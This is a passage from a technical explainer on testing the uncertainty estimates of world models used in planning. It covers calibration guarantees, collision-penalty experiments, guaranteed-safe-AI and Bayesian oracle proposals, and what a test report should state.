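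This limit applies to all decisions, including those where the agent rejects the suggestion. If the agent accepts only 10% of suggestions, a 5% limit still allows half of the accepted ones to be useless or harmful. The guarantee also assumes that new decisions resemble the calibration decisions, so it may not hold if the planner changes.

Zhu and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that holds however the planner adapts. It requires a finite world with known rewards and n samples of the outcome of every action in every state. With D states, m state-action pairs and a failure probability of α, each estimated distribution of next states is within

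√( (D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2n) )

of the true one in total variation distance, for all pairs at once. For 16 states, four actions and 1,000 samples of each pair, this is about 0.1 at α = 5%. If an episode has four steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent needs a predicted advantage of about 1.2, when the highest possible total reward is 4. The guarantee is expensive, and it works by leaving no state-action pair untested, so there is no outside region left.

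In simulated worlds of this size, checking suggestions against the error bound reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 decisions. The researchers also tested a looser version on language-model agents that call software tools, with a second model predicting the results. On the API-Bank benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 65% of requests by itself and 67% when it always accepted the second model's suggestions. Using Dual-Frontier to decide when to accept them raised the success rate to 98.6%.

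That last figure is worth checking independently, because it is possible only if the agent and the suggestions almost never fail on the same requests. If their failures were statistically independent, at least one of them would be right on only 88% of requests, and even a perfect choice between them could do no better.

In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu and colleagues also prove that when a plan fails, records of what the agent did may not reveal whether the model or the planner was at fault, however many episodes they cover. The answer can depend on an action the agent never tried. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in one such action, guesses from the records were right 50% of the time, compared with 100% after the researchers tested the untried action.

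### Uncertainty and danger

Designers often use uncertainty as a safety signal and penalise plans that the model is unsure about. *Learning from World Feedback*, which found almost no correlation between disagreement and closeness to obstacles, also tested what happens when a planner relies on such a penalty. A simulated robot crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a laser scanner to measure distances. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that ended in a collision as the weight of each penalty increased:

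| What the planner penalises | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Collision risk learned from past crashes | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| A short time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Closeness to the nearest obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |

The rise from 26% to 34% is about 1.75 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, so it is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. But the uncertainty penalty clearly didn't help, while the other three all helped. *Learning from World Feedback* attributes this to where the model was uncertain. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the obstacle's motion was easy to predict, so uncertainty was low near it. The penalty could therefore push the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

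The comparison favours the other signals in some ways, because distance to an obstacle measures almost exactly what causes a collision, and the learned risk needed examples of earlier crashes. The paper limits its claim to tasks where the robot can't observe the full state and costs change abruptly, as in a collision. The paper reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the robot observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

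Even the true prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a plan will work. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran planners with two world models on the block-pushing task Push-T. They used four groups of 256 trajectories, ranging from the expert's training data to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose as the situations became less familiar, but within each group the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

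One possible reason is that the error was averaged over each trajectory. A plan can work despite many small errors in free movement but fail because of one at the moment of contact. Maes and colleagues measured error, not uncertainty, so their result doesn't show that uncertainty estimates fail. It does mean that a model can pass a test of error and uncertainty and still be a poor basis for planning.

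Uncertainty estimates are meant to show how far to trust a predicted outcome, not how harmful that outcome would be, as the scoring section explained. Avoiding a crash is the job of the planner's cost function, so a robot needs both the estimate and the cost function. UNISafe's block-pulling results support this, because filtering for both known failures and unfamiliar situations prevented more failures than filtering for either alone.

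The reply doesn't justify using uncertainty as the only safety signal. Designers should first check on held-out data whether it predicts the harm in question, as *Learning from World Feedback* recommends.

### What AI safety proposals ask for

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on world models with known limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a framework with three parts: a world model of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to certify that the system meets the specification. The certificate is only as reliable as the model, so the framework also calls for a representation of the model's domain of applicability. A verifier could then reject any plan that leaves this domain. A four-cell test can look for errors in the declared domain, but it only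 samples queries, so it can't prove that the domain is correct.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would weigh many theories by their probability given the data, so that it stays uncertain where plausible theories disagree.

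Suppose one theory of the cart is that its wheels always grip, and another is that they slip above 8 newtons. Both predict the same results for gentle pushes, so a million gentle pushes would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the slipping theory starts with a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance of a crash from a 10-newton push, while the gripping theory predicts no chance of one, the average risk is 5%. A more cautious rule uses the highest risk under any plausible theory, which is 50%.

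Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied rules of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). If the true theory is among those considered, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability given the data never falls below δ times its starting value. With a starting value of 10% and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.5%, so a rule that checks every theory at or above 0.5% would include the true one with at least 95% probability.

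A Bayesian approach depends on several conditions that are hard to meet. If none of the candidate theories allows the wheels to slip, the method will not produce a warning about slipping. As many as 200 theories could each have a probability of 0.5%, and acting on the most pessimistic of them might rule out every useful action. Exact Bayesian calculations are also impractical for large neural networks, and approximations such as ensembles can collapse to nearly identical predictions.

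### What a test report should state

A reader of a test report should be able to repeat the test and see where its result applies. The report should therefore state:

- the saved version of the model, its training data, and how it calculates uncertainty
- the declared training region, the buffer, the checks for leakage, and whether the tester fixed all of these before seeing any results
- the number of queries in each cell, and how many independent trajectories they came from
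- the raw error, the coverage and width of the intervals, and the ranking scores for each cell separately
- whether the predictions respond correctly to familiar actions
- the threshold, the calibration data behind it, and whether the false-alarm rate applies to steps or whole trajectories
- the share of wrong predictions that the alarm caught in each outside cell, and the share of accurate ones that it rejected
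- which policy or planner produced the queries, and what the system does after an alarm
- the worst confident errors, described individually

The report should also include results for queries the intended planner chose, since these may be harder than random ones. If the planner can't run safely on the real system, the tester can run it in a simulator and say so.

If the alarm passes, the user can rely on it for the tested version of the model and the kinds of query in the test, at the measured detection rate. Even if the alarm caught all 200 wrong predictions in a cell, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Passing on hard pushes does not show that the alarm works for icy tracks or heavier carts, nor does passing on single steps show that it works for long rollouts. Retraining the model requires repeating the test, and changing the planner requires at least recalibrating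 the threshold and checking the planner's new queries.
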